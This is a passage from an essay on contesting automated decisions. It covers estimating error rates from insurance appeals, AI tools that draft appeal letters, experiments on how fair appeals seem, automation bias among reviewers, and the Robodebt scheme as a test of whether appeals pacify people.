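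Narrowing the range requires knowing how much more likely people are to appeal if the refusal is wrong. Let $e$ be the share of all refusals that are wrong, $s$ the share of appeals that succeed, and $k$ the ratio between the appeal rates of the wrongly and the rightly refused. If reviewers always get it right, then

$$\frac{e}{1-e} = \frac{1}{k} \times \frac{s}{1-s}$$

With $s$ at 80.7 per cent, the results are as follows.

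| Wrongly refused people are this many times as likely to appeal | Share of all refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely) | 81% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 40 | 9% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Patients with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which suggests the lower rows are closer. But very ill people, whose treatment may be the most clearly necessary, can be the least able to fight an insurer. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, because a doctor may have sent a missing test result with the appeal.

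An insurer or a regulator could estimate how often refusals are wrong by having independent doctors review a random sample, including refusals that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give the error rate to within about five percentage points, apart from the doctors' own mistakes. Reviewing 400 cases would cost very little when there are millions of refusals, and it would measure the quality of the decisions better than appeal statistics do.

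### Software that writes appeals

The American services Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health use AI to help patients draft appeals against their insurers. These tools mostly address the third condition. A letter that used to take an evening and some knowledge of insurance law now takes a few minutes, which should help people with little time or education the most. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) notes that one of the concerns in Australia's 2019 consultation on AI ethics was that these people are less able to contest decisions.

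If such tools work, the success rate of appeals may well fall. Suppose they double the share of refusals that people appeal, from 11.5 to 23 per cent, and only 60 per cent of appeals succeed because more people with weaker cases try. Successful appeals would still rise from 9.3 to 13.8 per cent of all refusals. An insurer could cite the lower success rate as evidence that its decisions had improved, even though more of its mistakes had been found. A company that sells appeal letters can't prove much with its customers' success rate either, because people who seek out such a service may have better cases than those who give up.

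The tools can't produce a payslip that no longer exists or give a reviewer the power to disagree. They could also make matters worse if organisations receive so many long, fluent appeals that they use software to answer them. A person might then win or lose without anyone considering her reasons. If her file contains a simple error, though, a quick automated correction may be all she wants.

### Whether an appeal makes people feel heard

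Researchers have mostly studied whether appeals make decisions seem fair, which is easier to measure than whether they give people control. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a story about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had turned down. Each participant read one of 24 versions. The versions varied in whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained its decision, and whether a human oversaw uncertain cases. Kim couldn't appeal in some versions, could object and add information in others, and could ask a new human reviewer for a fresh decision in the rest.

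Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem clearly fairer, and the experiment found no difference between them. Explanations made people think the bank had informed Kim better, but didn't increase the effect of an appeal. Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed. In an exploratory analysis, it made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased.

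The participants were much less impressed when they answered specific questions about Kim's voice and influence, on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Average rating | No appeal | Appeal with new information | New human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Offering an appeal improved the ratings, but they all stayed below zero. People seem to have thought that a bank with an appeals process was behaving more properly, without believing that Kim had much say. Of the 267 people, 47 wanted Kim to have a chance to discuss the decision with a human. But the same number praised the speed of a process without humans, so a bank can't simply give everyone what they asked for.

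An earlier experiment by Lyons and colleagues, which Yurrita and colleagues describe, had more encouraging results. Participants compared several appeal processes and judged the one that let people add new information the fairest, because it gave them a voice. When they had to choose between advantages, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who carried it out. The results may differ because people who see several processes side by side notice what each one adds, whereas Yurrita's participants saw only one, as someone refused by a real bank would. In a third experiment, on content moderation, Vaccaro and colleagues found that none of the appeal designs they tried improved perceptions of fairness.

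None of Yurrita's participants had lost anything, and the story ended before Kim appealed. The result therefore shows how people react to being told that an appeal is available. A bank that rejected every appeal without reading it could have used the same description, and participants would presumably have given it the same ratings.

A person can also have control without feeling in control. A woman whose bank corrects errors in her file without telling her may feel powerless, even though the facts in her favour reliably affect its decisions. To measure control itself, a researcher would have to follow real appeals, or put known errors in test files and count how many the procedure corrects.

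Interviews give a better idea of what people would do with a right to contest. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes and were asked to imagine that an Amsterdam system had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. The city had designed the system to estimate how likely it was that the owner of a reported address was breaking the rules, but never put it into use. Participants wanted to understand the decision by talking to officials and outsiders, to get help from the city and from others in the same position, and to know who was responsible for what. A form filled in alone at home offers little of this. The sample is small, and because it consists of homeowners, people facing a benefits agency may need even more help.

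### Whether reviewers correct the software

A reviewer who is free to disagree with the software may still not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* with students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer that alerted them to events requiring a response. When it failed to alert them, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the instruments to watch.

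Public officials don't always defer to algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert. In one of the earlier experiments, though, participants were more likely to follow negative advice about a teacher from an ethnic minority. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, but they took part soon after the childcare benefits affair, when they may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

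In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They also had information from the caller and public records that didn't fit the wrong score.

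This difference in information probably matters more than whether people trust machines in general. The students with the alert system stopped looking at the instruments, while the hotline staff had to talk to the caller anyway. It is also a good argument for appeals over routine human checks, because an appeal brings in someone who knows the case and says that the software is wrong. (None of the three studies tested reviewers of actual appeals, so this is an inference.)

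Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the software without being worse off for it. If a bank allows ten minutes per appeal and requires a manager's approval to reverse a decision but not to uphold it, even a sceptical reviewer will tend to confirm the software's decision. The legal test in the Uber cases is whether a reviewer has the knowledge and authority to change the outcome, and it doesn't directly cover such incentives.

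### The charge that appeals pacify people

Some critics think that procedural rights do harm because they calm people without reducing organisations' power. *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) makes this argument about the explanations that the EU's Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The organisation writes the explanation and has an interest in avoiding blame. For some complex models, several contradictory explanations fit equally well, so the organisation can choose the most soothing one. Metikoš concludes that people have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one, and argues for simpler models that outsiders can check.

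Edwards and Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that the search for a right to an explanation could distract from better remedies and encourage a "transparency fallacy". They placed more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments and certification, which don't depend on individuals defending themselves.

Yurrita's loan experiment gives this criticism some support, since merely mentioning an appeal made the process seem fairer. But the same participants still rated Kim's influence as low, so the mention did not fully pacify them. Robodebt also supports the criticism. The people who reached the tribunal were among the scheme's most determined opponents, and those who won received a private ruling that applied only to their own debt. Recalculating Masterton's debt similarly removed a plaintiff who could have won a judgment for everyone. An agency that settles with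 whoever complains loudest will gradually remove its best-prepared opponents, even if it has no plan to pacify anyone.

Defenders of individual appeals can reply that the appeals produced the evidence that eventually ended the scheme. Carney understood the legal flaw because people had brought their cases to him, and his article led to the legal advice of 2018. The Royal Commission later counted hundreds of adverse rulings, which made it much harder to claim that the government had not known.

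This reply is right about Robodebt, but much depended on luck. The evidence became useful because a law professor left the tribunal and decided to speak publicly. In the meantime, the government sent demands to hundreds of thousands of people. Appeals can contribute to wider challenges more reliably if the tribunal publishes its rulings, if advice centres and journalists can see how many people have the same complaint, and if the agency has to respond to a ruling beyond the individual case.

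An agency can't follow every ruling it loses, because tribunal members disagree with one another. In the Robodebt cases, 114 decisions accepted averaging, although the Royal Commission noted that they hadn't considered the relevant law. A workable rule would give the agency a short period either to appeal to a body whose decision is public and binding or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. The agency would have to suspend collection from all of them until it had done one or the other. This would sometimes delay the recovery of money that people did owe. If the rule had applied from Carney's first decision in March 2017, the government would have had to defend averaging in public that year, more than two years before it abandoned the method.
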